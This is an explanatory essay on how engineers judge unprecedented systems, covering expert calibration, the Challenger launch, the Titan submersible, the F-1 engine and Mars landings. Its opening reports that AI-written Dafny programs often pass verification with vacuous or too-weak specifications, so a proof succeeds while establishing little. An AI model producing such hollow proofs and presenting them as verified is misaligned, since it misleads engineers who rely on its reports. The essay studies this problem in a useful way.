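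Models have had more trouble writing a verified program from scratch, which requires a specification and a proof as well as code, according to *AlgoVeri* (2026). *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a collection of more than 12,000 problems in which the model receives the specification and must write the code and proof. When the collection appeared, models solved only 27 percent of the problems in Lean, the hardest of its three languages, although leading systems could prove more than 90 percent of a well-known set of olympiad-level math statements. Many test programs are also short. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) notes that two widely used Dafny collections consist of textbook tasks averaging 19 lines.

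A high success rate can be misleading if the model also writes the specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier method with Claude Opus 4.7. On one set of simple programming tasks, the Dafny checker accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be, so the checker had established little more than that they would finish without certain kinds of error. Only 1.9 percent referred to a separately defined specification. Vempaty and colleagues blamed the practice of reporting a single percentage as "verified", not the earlier method, whose instructions to the model did not ask for a statement of the result. They also pointed out that a program can state its requirement adequately without referring to a separate specification, so the 1.9 percent does not estimate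 how many proofs were meaningful.

Requiring a separate specification does not solve the problem, because the specification can be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should find the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer not be negative, a program that always answers 0 satisfies it. The checker will accept a proof that this program meets the specification, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

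Their own system required every verified program to refer to a separate specification, but 11.5 percent of the verified programs on one set of tasks, and 14.8 percent on a harder set, failed tests that the model had not seen. On the harder set, the system produced a complete and correct result in 535 of 6,870 attempts, or 7.8 percent. Newer models may do better, and a failed test does not always mean that the specification was wrong, since the error could be in the test or in the translation into another programming language.

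If models make proofs easy to produce, engineers will be able to check many more programs against their specifications. They will still have to decide whether each specification describes what they need, including the largest array or the fastest rocket that the program will have to handle. A model that writes both the specification and the code can leave the same thing out of both, and the proof will still succeed.

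## How well experts judge what they have never seen

Engineers rely on judgment to decide whether a specification is right and to make most other decisions about an unprecedented system. Psychologists have studied when such judgment deserves trust, and engineers have occasionally tested their own by writing down a forecast before something broke.

### When intuition is a skill

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), compared two lines of psychological research that seemed to conflict. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if they saw nothing wrong with it. Kahneman had assessed officer candidates for the Israeli army. He felt sure he could predict how each would perform, but results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless. Kahneman and Klein expected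 to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

Herbert Simon held that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. Something in the situation reminds the expert of what she has learned, and her memory supplies the answer. Nurses in newborn intensive care units, for example, could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, but at first could not explain how. By asking them about particular cases, researchers identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

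On this view, an expert's intuition is reliable only if her surroundings contain dependable signs of what is about to happen and she has practised reading them with quick, clear feedback. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, and an experienced fire commander has seen many fires. Publicly available information gives a trader hardly any sign of what a share price will do, so years of trading will not make his hunches reliable. Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. One early twentieth-century physician often suspected that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients, and so caused the illness he had predicted.

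Kahneman and Klein mention the case of firefighters entering a skyscraper in which the heat shielding on the structural supports is unexpectedly damaged. The steel weakens according to the usual laws, but the firefighters have had no opportunity to learn how such a building behaves. The builders of a new kind of rocket are in a similar position. What they need to know is regular enough to learn, but they have had no feedback from the regime the rocket will enter, whereas Shah gets feedback whenever he runs new code.

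Builders may have years of feedback from similar systems and still learn little about rare failures, because nearly all of that feedback will be successes. *The reliability of the geotechnical enterprise* (Christian, 2007) shows with a calculation how little a good result can prove. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a site contains a soil layer that would liquefy in an earthquake. If the layer exists, each hole she drills has a 30 percent chance of finding it. If it doesn't, each hole has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. After three holes find nothing, Bayes' rule lowers the probability only to 29 percent.

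Experts may at least notice when a situation is unfamiliar. Kahneman and Klein regard this as a sign of real expertise, and Klein thought engineers were fairly good at declining questions outside their field. But professionals are usually skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, and neither they nor observers can easily tell which are which. Their confidence is a poor guide, because it often depends more on whether the information is consistent than on whether it is good. A designer therefore can't use her confidence to judge whether her intuition applies to a new design.

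### An embankment loaded until it failed

In 1974 engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were able to compare experts' forecasts with a real collapse. A highway embankment north of Boston, about 40 feet high, had stood on 120 feet of clay since 1968. The engineers planned to pile earth on one section until it failed, alongside an international workshop. Seven recognised experts predicted how much more earth this would take. Each also gave a range that he thought had a 50 percent chance of containing the answer. Mary Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke published the results in 1976, and Christian describes them.

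The embankment failed after the team had added 18.7 feet. The experts' best estimates averaged 15.6 feet. Christian considers this a good estimate because the clay has to carry the whole embankment, including the part already there, and the estimate of total height at failure was within about 5 percent of the true value. Yet none of the seven ranges contained 18.7 feet. If each range had an even chance of containing the true value, and the experts' errors were independent, all seven would miss only once in 128 such contests. The experts worked from the same data about the clay, so their errors were probably related, which makes seven misses less surprising than if the errors were independent. But they had also given a minimum and a maximum, and the true value lay outside those limits for four of the seven.

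*The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques* (Winkler, Hora and Baca, 1992) describes the ranges as 95 percent intervals, which would make the experts look far worse, but its table of results treats them as 50 percent ranges, as Christian does.

Besides their intuition, the experts had geological data, test drillings and measurements from the earlier filling to use in their computational models, according to Winkler and colleagues. As a group they estimated the failure height reasonably well, but each misjudged how far off his own estimate might be, which a builder also needs to know to avoid a collapse.

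Audience members also made forecasts, with much less time to prepare. Of their 26 ranges, 16 contained the right answer, slightly more than the 13 expected on average if they had judged their own uncertainty perfectly. Christian says it is unclear why they did better than the experts. Perhaps people who knew less about the clay gave wider ranges. A wide enough range will always contain the right answer, so the audience's forecasts were not necessarily more useful.

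Overconfidence of this kind is common but not universal. Winkler and colleagues reviewed studies in which experts gave ranges for quantities that researchers could check:

| Who made the estimates | Number | Expected to fall outside the range | Actually fell outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters, on temperature | 432 | 25% | 21% |
| Space scientists, on the reliability of equipment | 80 | 10% | 44% |
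| Atmospheric scientists, on how substances disperse | 396 | 10% | 37% |
| Physicists, on a physical constant | 27 | 2% | 11% |

The physicists had excellent theories and careful measurements, but they still underestimated their uncertainty. The weather forecasters, who make the same kind of forecast constantly and soon learn whether they were right, were among the best judges. Another study examined 17,514 forecasts of rain or snow in Chicago and found that the stated probabilities matched the actual frequencies almost perfectly. But forecasters' skill did not carry over to similar, less familiar forecasts. When a researcher asked them to predict quantities such as the total rain over the next five days, 30 percent of the outcomes fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2 percent.

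People can reduce their overconfidence somewhat by looking for reasons they might be wrong. In a study that Winkler and colleagues cite, subjects judged their own uncertainty better after listing reasons for and against their answers, and almost all the improvement came from the reasons against. Klein's "premortem" applies the same idea to projects. Team members imagine their plan has already ended in disaster and write down why. This may bring out doubts they had kept to themselves, but it cannot reveal a cause that none of them can imagine.

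### Comparing judgment with calculation

Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgments with those of simple formulas or other mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65. One advantage of formulas is that they always give the same answer to the same information, while people often do not. But to construct such a formula, researchers need many similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change, and they have neither for the first system of its kind.

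Engineers can instead calculate from physical theory, but they still need judgment to choose the model. Winkler and colleagues describe an exercise in which eight teams assessed the same safety system for a French reactor. Each team built a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a failure to the combinations of faults that could cause it. The highest estimate of the chance of failure was 25 times the lowest. After the teams had compared their reasoning, the ratio rose to 36. It fell to 9 when they all used the same fault tree, and to almost 1 when they also used the same data. So nearly all of the disagreement came from the choice of fault tree and data rather than the calculation. The teams' final agreement does not show that they were right, because nobody knew the system's true failure rate.

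*Undrained Deformation Behavior of Partially Consolidated Boston Blue Clay* compares three methods' predictions of how much the clay at the Boston embankment would settle under added load with the measured settlement. All three came within 100 percent of the measured values. The most elaborate method, which divides the ground into many small elements, overestimated the settlement, and the other two underestimated it. An engineer who used all three would at least have seen that they disagreed.

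Later contests have tested calculation more than unaided judgment. In 2012 Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons and engineering laboratory, asked researchers to predict how a steel specimen of an unfamiliar shape would tear. The organisers supplied measurements of the material and kept the test results secret until the predictions were in. Thirteen teams took part, using methods from simple engineering calculations to elaborate simulations. Their predictions varied widely even though the steel was an ordinary commercial alloy, and the organisers concluded that this kind of fracture remained difficult to predict. In 2016 a group at the University of Newcastle in Australia held a contest about a test embankment on soft clay at Ballina, in New South Wales. The engineers there predicted gradual movements and water pressures, so the results are weaker evidence of how well engineers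 can forecast a collapse.

Experience can sometimes correct a calculation. Engineers who test soil samples from one site often find that their measurements vary by 30 percent or more. The *2021 Terzaghi Lecture* (2023), on risk in geotechnical engineering, points out that if all of this variation were in the ground, structures built on soil would fail much more often than they do. Some of the variation comes from errors in the tests, and some averages out over a large volume of soil, so an engineer who put the raw variation into her formulas would overestimate the failure rate.

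Without such a record, a disagreement between experts and a model is hard to resolve. Dutch engineers often suspect that the legally required method of assessing flood defences overstates some dikes' chances of failing. In *Expert judgment-based reliability analysis of the Dutch flood defense system*, Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok therefore had experts estimate these probabilities for dikes along the Rhine and compared the estimates with the model's results. This can show where the experts and the model differ, but major dikes fail too rarely to show quickly which is right. Even a widely held belief can be wrong for a long time. According to the *2021 Terzaghi Lecture*, people in the early 1900s preferred Panama to other canal routes partly because they thought the site was free of natural hazards. Engineers now know that earthquakes, floods and storms all threaten the canal.

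One way to choose between experts is to test them on related questions with known answers. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) examined 49 studies of expert judgment and found that chance could not explain the differences in the experts' performance. Giving more weight to the better performers made the combined estimates 58 percent better than equal weighting did, by the paper's measure of prediction error. A space agency could use this method to choose advisers for a new spacecraft, but it would still have to decide which questions were similar enough to the one it could not test.

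### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol argued against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* the next morning. Their company made the shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed the joints between segments with pairs of rubber O-rings. The forecast was about 31°F (−1°C), and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C). After that earlier launch, the engineer Roger Boisjoly had found soot where hot gas had leaked past the first ring of a pair.

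Cold stiffens the rubber rings that seal a booster's joints. When the booster ignites, the pressure bends the joints and widens the gaps, and each ring has to spring outwards within a fraction of a second to keep its gap closed. Thiokol engineers had tested this in 1985 by squeezing a ring between two plates and then moving the plates slightly apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

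Managers at NASA were not convinced. Gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so cold did not seem to be the only cause. The managers asked the engineers to quantify their concern. Boisjoly later testified that he had no data to do so, but knew that the conditions were "away from goodness in the current data base". Thiokol first recommended waiting until the temperature was at least 53°F, the lowest at which a shuttle had flown. After NASA objected, Thiokol's managers met privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They then approved the launch. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds into its flight after a joint in one booster leaked, and all seven people on board died.

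In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published an analysis of what NASA could have predicted from its earlier flights. They had booster data from 23 launches. On seven of these, hot gas had damaged or passed the main ring in at least one of the six joints in the pair of boosters. The temperatures at those seven launches were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, which alone show little pattern. But the other 16 launches were all at 66°F or above, so damage had occurred on all four launches below 65°F and on only three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include the four coldest was 1 in 253.

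Dalal and his colleagues then used logistic regression, a method of relating the probability of an event to another quantity. They wrote *p* for the probability of damage to a joint's main ring and *t* for the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, and assumed that the logarithm of the odds lies on a straight line:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bt*

The probability stays between 0 and 1 at any temperature. The values that best fit the 23 flights are *a* = 5.085 and *b* = −0.1156, so each degree of cooling raises the odds of damage by about 12 percent. At 31°F the log-odds are 1.50, so the odds are about 4.5 to 1 and the probability of damage is 82 percent.

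| Temperature | Estimated chance of damage at each joint | Expected number of joints damaged, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 70°F | 5% | 0.3 |
| 60°F | 14% | 0.8 |
| 53°F (coldest earlier launch) | 26% | 1.6 |
| 45°F | 47% | 2.8 |
| 31°F | 82% | 4.9 |

Damage to a main ring did not necessarily destroy a shuttle, because each joint had a second ring. Dalal and his colleagues had much less evidence about how often the second ring would also fail. They estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure at 31°F as at least 13 percent, and said that waiting until 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 percent.

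The prediction of 82 percent is for 31°F, 22 degrees colder than any launch in the data. Even if the straight line is correct, 23 flights are too few to determine its slope precisely, and a standard 90 percent confidence interval for the prediction runs from about 24 to 98 percent. The line also might not continue below 53°F, where the risk might have levelled off or risen more steeply. As with the two formulas for the platform, the launch data could not decide between these possibilities, so the engineers relied on what they knew about cold rubber. The tests with the plates gave them good reason to expect more damage at 31°F than at 53°F, but did not allow them to estimate a probability.

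This was probably enough for the decision. Even if the risk had levelled off at 53°F, NASA should have expected damage at one or two joints, and it could have waited for warmer weather, which would have done far less harm than losing a shuttle. The statisticians knew which cause to study because the accident had already happened, but NASA and Thiokol that evening had the records of all 23 flights. If the engineers had compared the temperatures of flights with and without damage, managers who had never handled a damaged ring could have checked the pattern themselves. Kosoy expects this benefit from putting an argument into mathematics.

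Boisjoly's judgment fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions better than it might seem. He had never seen a launch in freezing weather, but he had examined boosters after earlier flights and could recognise a worse leak when he saw one. He claimed only that colder weather made a launch more dangerous, and he was right. The managers treated his inability to quantify the danger as a reason to go ahead. In effect, they asked the engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe, instead of asking for evidence that it was safe so far outside previous experience.

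### The *Titan* submersible

Stockton Rush, who headed the American company OceanGate, had the authority to act on his own judgment. OceanGate built the submersible *Titan* to take paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres down. Most crewed submersibles for such depths have a spherical metal cabin, but *Titan*'s was a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium ends. *Titan* imploded on 18 June 2023, killing Rush and the four others on board.

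The US Coast Guard's report of August 2025 and the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) report of October 2025 both found serious faults in how OceanGate had designed and tested *Titan*. Rush had decided against having the vessel classed, a process in which an independent organisation reviews the design and inspects the vessel. He argued that outside rules held back innovation. In 2018 David Lochridge, the company's director of marine operations, objected that nobody had scanned the hull for flaws, and OceanGate fired him. That year, more than 30 people from the submersible industry signed a letter warning Rush that his experimental approach could end in catastrophe. OceanGate replaced the first hull after it cracked, but the NTSB concluded that the company had not tested the vessel enough to know how strong it was or how long it would last.

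OceanGate relied instead on sensors that detected sounds from the hull and measured its deformation. On 15 July 2022, as *Titan* returned from its 80th dive, the people on board heard a loud bang. Rush attributed it to the hull shifting in its frame. On later dives, however, the gauges showed the hull deforming differently under pressure than before. The investigators concluded that layers of the carbon fibre had begun to separate. According to the NTSB, OceanGate's analysis of the sensor data was flawed, so the company did not realise that it needed to take *Titan* out of service immediately. The Coast Guard also found that OceanGate had not properly investigated signs of damage from 2022. The company kept using the vessel, and the hull imploded on its 88th dive.

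Rush had plenty of practice, but the feedback was misleading. Each time *Titan* came back, he seemed to have more reason to trust the hull, even though repeated dives could worsen existing damage. The formulas for estimating reliability from failure-free hours assume a constant failure rate. The failure rate of a hull that weakens with use rises, so its past dives may be poor evidence that the next will be safe.

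Monitoring can make up for limited knowledge when engineers plan how to respond to what they see. Christian describes the observational method, which engineers use for dams and foundations. They consider how the ground might behave differently than expected and prepare a response to each possibility, then take measurements during the work and change the design or construction if necessary. OceanGate monitored its hull but had never established which readings meant that the hull was near failure, because it had not tested enough similar hulls until they broke. Even if it had, the passengers on the fatal dive would have needed a long warning to get back to the surface.

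Christian adds that the engineer must have access to whoever can change the plan. Boisjoly and his colleagues reached the people who could have postponed the launch but failed to persuade them. Rush could have retired *Titan* after the bang without having to persuade anyone, but he was judging a hull he had designed, promoted and often piloted.

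## Systems that can be tried many times and systems that get one attempt

The engineers who developed the F-1 rocket engine tested engines until they broke, and OceanGate could have done the same with more hulls. A Mars lander, however, is a one-attempt system, meaning its first full use must succeed.

### The F-1 engine

Five F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. Each produced about 1.5 million pounds of thrust, five times as much as the engine on which designers had modelled its first injectors. An injector is a plate with small holes that spray fuel and liquid oxygen into the combustion chamber, and the F-1's was about a metre across. *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) reports that engineers ran 44 full-scale tests of early injectors in 1959 and 1960. In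 20 of them, the pressure in the chamber began to swing violently by itself. According to NASA, such swings could burn through the chamber within milliseconds.

Engineers call this combustion instability. If the pressure rises slightly in one part of the chamber, the propellants there may burn faster, which raises the pressure further. The disturbance can travel round the chamber as a wave, about 500 times a second in the F-1, gaining energy from the burning. As at Tacoma Narrows, the motion produces the force that sustains it. Nobody could calculate in advance whether a given injector would allow this, because it depends on how jets of liquid collide, break into drops, evaporate, mix and burn while the wave disturbs each of these steps.

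The engineers worked on the problem from October 1962 to September 1966 in a programme called Project First, which accounted for about 2,000 of the roughly 3,200 full-scale tests in the engine's development. Because instability started by itself only some of the time, a smooth run was weak evidence that the engine was stable. The engineers therefore exploded less than a gram of powder inside the running engine, which created a pressure disturbance about as large as the normal pressure. To qualify for flight, the engine had to damp out the disturbance within 45 milliseconds, or about 22 cycles of the wave. In late 1964 the limit used by Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, was still 100 milliseconds.

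| Injector | Time to recover from a charge |
|---|---|
| Early version with baffles | Did not recover |
| Larger fuel holes | 183 ms on average, ranging from 10 to 530 |
| Still larger fuel holes, with the fuel jets meeting farther from the plate | 27 ms on average |
| Later version | About 60 ms |
| The same version, with the oxygen jets next to the baffles turned away from them | Less than 13 ms |

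The baffles were metal blades that divided the face of the injector into 13 compartments. No F-1 injector ever recovered reliably without them, whatever its pattern of holes. Oefelein and Yang could still only offer hypotheses about exactly how the baffles worked.

The engineers used a rough idea of the cause to decide which designs to try, then tested them to see which changes worked. Experiments at Princeton had suggested that fuel burning close to the plate sustained the wave, so the engineers enlarged the fuel holes to make bigger drops, which took longer to evaporate and burned farther away. They tried only about 30 of the 210 possible combinations of 14 hole patterns and 15 baffle arrangements, and over 90 percent of the tests used two related patterns with the same baffle.

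They also extrapolated freely, because they could check the result soon afterwards. Tests with oxygen entering at 42 and 52 metres a second led them to expect recovery within 10 milliseconds at speeds above 61. They altered an injector to run at 68.5 metres a second and set off six charges. The engine recovered within 14 milliseconds every time, close to what they had expected. But it became less efficient, and the oxygen needed far more pressure to get through the holes, drawbacks that a designer with only one engine would have discovered in flight.

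The charges provided much stronger evidence than smooth running could, because engineers did not have to wait for a rare disturbance. One version of the injector ran for a total of 38,798 seconds without spontaneous instability. Each launch used five engines for about two and a half minutes, so by the rule for failure-free tests, that record alone could not have ruled out a risk of about 6 percent per launch. Engineers also ran the final injector at between 79 and 119 percent of its rated thrust and varied the mixture of fuel and oxygen. They were therefore mostly interpolating when an F-1 flew. According to NASA, all 65 engines on the 13 Saturn V flights ran without combustion instability.

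But a rocket could be unstable even if its engines were stable. On Apollo 6, in April 1968, the whole Saturn V shook lengthwise about five times a second because small changes in thrust and the stretching of the structure reinforced each other. Tests of an engine on a stand could not have revealed this. Because Apollo 6 was uncrewed, NASA was able to correct the problem before it put a crew on the next Saturn V.

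### Landing *Curiosity*

Kosoy argued that engineers need theory to know what tests on Earth imply for Mars, which is quite an accurate description of how NASA prepares a landing. The rover *Curiosity*, which weighed nearly a tonne, reached Mars in August 2012. A heat shield took off most of its speed, a parachute slowed it further, and a rocket-powered platform called the sky crane lowered it to the ground on cables. The landing took about seven minutes and radio signals needed about 14 to reach Earth, so the engineers could not intervene. They could not rehearse the landing on Earth either, because gravity here is more than twice as strong and the air near the ground is roughly a hundred times as dense.

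The engineers who designed the Curiosity rover's Mars landing began by limiting how much of the system was new. The capsule had the same basic shape as the capsules of the two Viking landers of 1976, and it used the same type of parachute, so some of the data from earlier landings still applied. But the sky crane had never flown, and no earlier Mars lander had steered itself through the atmosphere.

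The engineers then tested the parts under conditions on Earth that matched Mars in the ways that mattered for each part. For example, they opened the parachute in a very large wind tunnel and flew the landing radar over the desert under a helicopter and on a jet. From these tests they estimated quantities such as the parachute's drag and the radar's error at a given height, along with the uncertainty in each.

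A simulation of the whole descent combined these numbers using the laws of motion. Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center ran it thousands of times, each time drawing the air density, wind, angle of entry and many other quantities at random from their likely ranges. This technique, called the Monte Carlo method, shows what happens when several things go slightly wrong together. If three independent sources of error typically shift the landing point by 5, 4 and 3 kilometres, their typical combined effect is √(5² + 4² + 3²), or about 7 kilometres, while adding them directly gives 12. If one cause, such as a dust storm, produces all three errors at once, 12 kilometres is more realistic, so the engineers also have to know which errors occur together.

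Finally, they compared the simulated landings with what the hardware could withstand, and changed the design or the flight plan where the margin was too small. If none of 8,000 simulated landings fails, the chance of failure in the simulation is probably below 1 in 2,700, but the chance on Mars could be much higher if the simulation leaves something out.

Earlier missions gave the *Curiosity* team some evidence of how well landings could be predicted. In 2004, the rovers *Spirit* and *Opportunity* both landed within 15 kilometres of their predicted positions. According to *MSL DSENDS EDL Analysis and Operations*, steering was expected to bring *Curiosity* down within an area of 25 by 20 kilometres, which the team later reduced to about 20 by 7. The rover landed about 2.4 kilometres from the centre of that area. Its parachute, built to withstand 289 kilonewtons, was subjected to roughly 156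 as it opened.

This is good evidence for Kosoy's view. The engineers used separate tests to predict how a new system would behave as a whole in a place it had never been, and they could not have done so without the equations in the simulation. But a single landing near the middle of the predicted area is only weak evidence that the simulation gets rare outcomes right. NASA used the same simulation program again for *Perseverance*, a slightly heavier rover that landed in February 2021. According to *Assessment of the Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation*, this was the ninth successful landing on Mars, so the predictions have gradually acquired a track record.

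### Parachutes that tore

Between the *Curiosity* and *Perseverance* missions, NASA found that it had been wrong about what one of its tests could establish. It was developing a parachute 30 metres across for heavier landers, and tested it on a saucer-shaped vehicle high above Hawaii, where the thin air resembles that of Mars. On 28 June 2014 the parachute ripped very soon after it began to inflate. Engineers redesigned it, and on 8 June 2015 the new version opened fully or almost fully at nearly two and a half times the speed of sound, then tore apart a split second later, SpaceNews reported.

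The engineers had tested the strength of such parachutes at low speed near the ground, and believed that those tests covered the loads of a supersonic opening. The idea is reasonable. The force on an open parachute depends mainly on the dynamic pressure, which is half the density of the air times the square of the speed. A gale at ground level can therefore press on the fabric as hard as a supersonic wind does in very thin air:

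| | Test near the ground | Opening at twice the speed of sound |
|---|---|---|
| Density of the air (kg per cubic metre) | 1.2 | 0.0056 |
| Speed (metres a second) | 40 | 600 |
| Dynamic pressure (pascals) | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |

Such a test does not match density or speed, as their rows in the table show. A supersonic parachute fills in a fraction of a second, behind a shock wave, while parts of the fabric are still folded. Even if the total force is the same, it may fall on a few strips of cloth before the rest can share it. After the two failures, engineers concluded that, for at least some parachutes, the fabric may be under more stress at supersonic speed than in low-speed tests. They had matched one quantity but not another that mattered, as Froude would have done if he had scaled up a model ship's total resistance without treating friction separately.

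This also cast doubt on the older type of parachute, which every American Mars lander had used. NASA had last tested that type at full size and supersonic speed for Viking. Since then it had changed the materials, increased the size and the loads, and reduced the margins, relying on low-speed tests to show that the parachutes were strong enough. Every landing with these parachutes had been consistent with this reasoning, but none had shown how close its parachute had come to tearing.

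NASA therefore set up a new series of tests for *Perseverance*, called ASPIRE, in which a small rocket carried each parachute high above the Earth. For the first flight, in October 2017, the engineers used a copy of *Curiosity*'s parachute and aimed for the load the original had met on Mars. Since the original had worked, a failure would have pointed to a fault in the test. They then flew a stronger version of the same design twice in 2018, raising the load each time. On the last flight it withstood 300 kilonewtons, according to Aerospace America, about 85 percent more than the engineers expected on Mars.

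Muppidi, O'Farrell and colleagues (2018) describe one remaining difference. The test parachutes opened behind a slender rocket 0.74 metres wide, but *Perseverance*'s would open behind a blunt capsule 4.5 metres wide, which disturbs the air much more. The engineers still had to estimate this effect by calculation. *Perseverance*'s parachute worked on Mars. The ASPIRE flights did not explain why the 30-metre parachutes had torn, because they tested a smaller parachute of a different design.

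### *Schiaparelli*

The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its *Schiaparelli* lander in October 2016 because of a movement that the agency's simulations had not predicted. The lander was meant to demonstrate the technology for a later mission. Everything went as planned up to and including the opening of its parachute, at a height of 12 kilometres and a speed of 1,730 kilometres an hour, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016).

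ESA's *ExoMars 2016* (2017), the report of the board that investigated the crash, describes how the lander swung faster than the engineers had expected as its parachute filled. For about a second, it rotated faster than its sensor could report. The software calculated the lander's tilt as if it had been turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate, when it was really swinging back and forth. The result was wrong by about 165 degrees, so the software treated the lander as almost upside down.

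The mistake had no serious effect until the software began to use the radar. A radar measures distance along its own beam, so the software multiplied that distance by the cosine of the tilt to get the height. For a tilt of 165 degrees the cosine is −0.97, so a measured distance of 4 kilometres would give a height of about −3.9 kilometres, which is below the ground. The software therefore released the parachute, fired the braking rockets for 3 seconds instead of about 30, and switched on the equipment meant for use after landing. *Schiaparelli* was still about 3.7 kilometres up, and it hit the ground at roughly 150 metres a second.

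*European Mars Lander Crash Caused by 1-Second Glitch* reports that engineers later reproduced the sequence by feeding the faulty information into a simulation of the control system. BBC News' *Schiaparelli* lists several causes, including too little modelling of how the lander would move under its parachute, poor handling of the sensor's readings, and an inadequate approach to detecting faults. Thousands of simulation runs could not have revealed the problem if every run assumed too gentle a swing. Like the engineers of Ariane 5, ESA had a model that could show the failure but did not test it before the flight with the input that would have triggered the failure.

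The board nevertheless thought that *Schiaparelli* could have survived the unexpected swing if the software had included other checks. A lander that has been descending on a parachute for less than two minutes cannot be several kilometres underground, and a programmer can write a test for this without knowing how parachutes behave. Such a test protects against any error that leads to the same impossible result, including errors nobody anticipated.

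According to Astronomy Now, the board noted that the lander had come very close to succeeding. If it had, the engineers would have learned less. In a statement quoted by IFLScience, Jan Wörner, then the head of ESA, said that without the sensor problem, they "probably would not have identified the other weak spots". They might then have carried those weaknesses over to the next lander, trusting the design because it had flown successfully.

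### The first flight of the Space Shuttle

John Young and Robert Crippen flew the Space Shuttle *Columbia* on its first trip to orbit on 12 April 1981. NASA had tested the engines on the ground and had dropped a shuttle from an airliner to see how it glided and landed, but no shuttle had been launched or had re-entered the atmosphere. NASA had put crews on earlier spacecraft only after uncrewed trials. An uncrewed trial of the Shuttle would have required changes to the vehicle, which relied on its crew for steps such as lowering the landing gear. The Soviet Union flew its own shuttle, *Buran*, without a crew in 1988, so NASA's use of a crew on the first flight was partly a choice.

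*Columbia* had a hinged panel at the tail, called the body flap, that pushed the nose down when lowered. Engineers had predicted that the flap would need to be at about 7 to 9 degrees during the fastest part of the re-entry. In flight, the nose tended to rise more than expected, and the computers had to lower the flap to about 16 degrees to hold it. *Experimental and Computational Analysis of Shuttle Orbiter Hypersonic Trim Anomaly* (Brauckmann, Paulson and Weilmuenster, 1995) gives the error as about 0.03 in the pitching-moment coefficient, which measures how strongly the air turns the nose up or down.

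Researchers proposed several explanations for the error. *Navier-Stokes simulations of Orbiter aerodynamic characteristics including pitch trim and bodyflap* (1994) attributes it to the chemistry of very hot air. At 7 kilometres a second, each kilogram of air meets the shuttle with about 24.5 million joules of energy, roughly seven times what it takes to split all the oxygen molecules in it. The splitting absorbs energy and slightly changes the distribution of pressure along the underside, with less of it towards the tail. Wind tunnels can reach a high Mach number, the ratio of the air's speed to the speed of sound, by letting air expand until it is very cold, because sound travels more slowly in cold air. The air then has too little energy to split its molecules. The tests had matched the Mach number but not the energy, which is the same kind of mistake as with the parachutes.

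The 1994 simulations came within 10 percent of the flap angles measured in flight. This confirms that the missing cause was enough to explain the error, but the researchers knew the measured angles beforehand. Engineers in the 1970s knew that air molecules break apart at very high temperatures, but they lacked computers that could calculate how this would affect the flow around an entire shuttle.

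*Columbia* landed safely because the flap could move to about 22.5 degrees, almost three times the predicted angle. If the error had been nearly twice as large, the flap would have reached its limit and the computers would have had to rely on the wings' control surfaces. The designers had not foreseen this error, but they had allowed for errors in the wind-tunnel data. They based some of these allowances on how far such predictions had missed for earlier aircraft, which engineers can do even without knowing what a model omits.

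The safe landing does not show that the decision to fly was sound. NASA's analysts later estimated that each of the early shuttle flights had roughly a 1 in 10 chance of killing the crew. At that level of risk, an engineer who judged the design by its first flight had about a 90 percent chance of being reassured.

### Errors that a margin can absorb

The margin on *Columbia* worked because the consequences of the error grew in proportion to its size. The error in the pitching moment required a few more degrees of flap deflection, which was within the flap's range. The same is true of cloth that is a little weaker than expected or air that is a little thinner. *Schiaparelli* had no such protection in its software, and a stronger parachute or more fuel would not have helped. An error of 80 degrees in the tilt would have made the calculated height too small, but an error of more than 90 degrees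 made it negative, which caused the software to run a different part of its program.

Engineers can make software behave more like the flap by having it reject impossible values, compare independent measurements, and fall back on a safe action when the measurements disagree. But the engineers need to know which values are impossible and which actions are safe. An aircraft whose instruments disagree can often keep flying while the crew works out why, but a lander falling towards Mars can crash if it doesn't act within seconds.

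Choosing a margin also requires some theory. ASPIRE's 85 percent margin is reassuring because the engineers applied it to a parachute opening at supersonic speed. The same margin in a low-speed test would have protected against a larger total force but perhaps not against an uneven one. Shah is right that no theorem guaranteed any of these landings, and the engineers used margins in place of exact predictions. But they chose what to test and how much margin to add using explicit physical models, and the worst surprises came where those models matched the wrong conditions or left something out.

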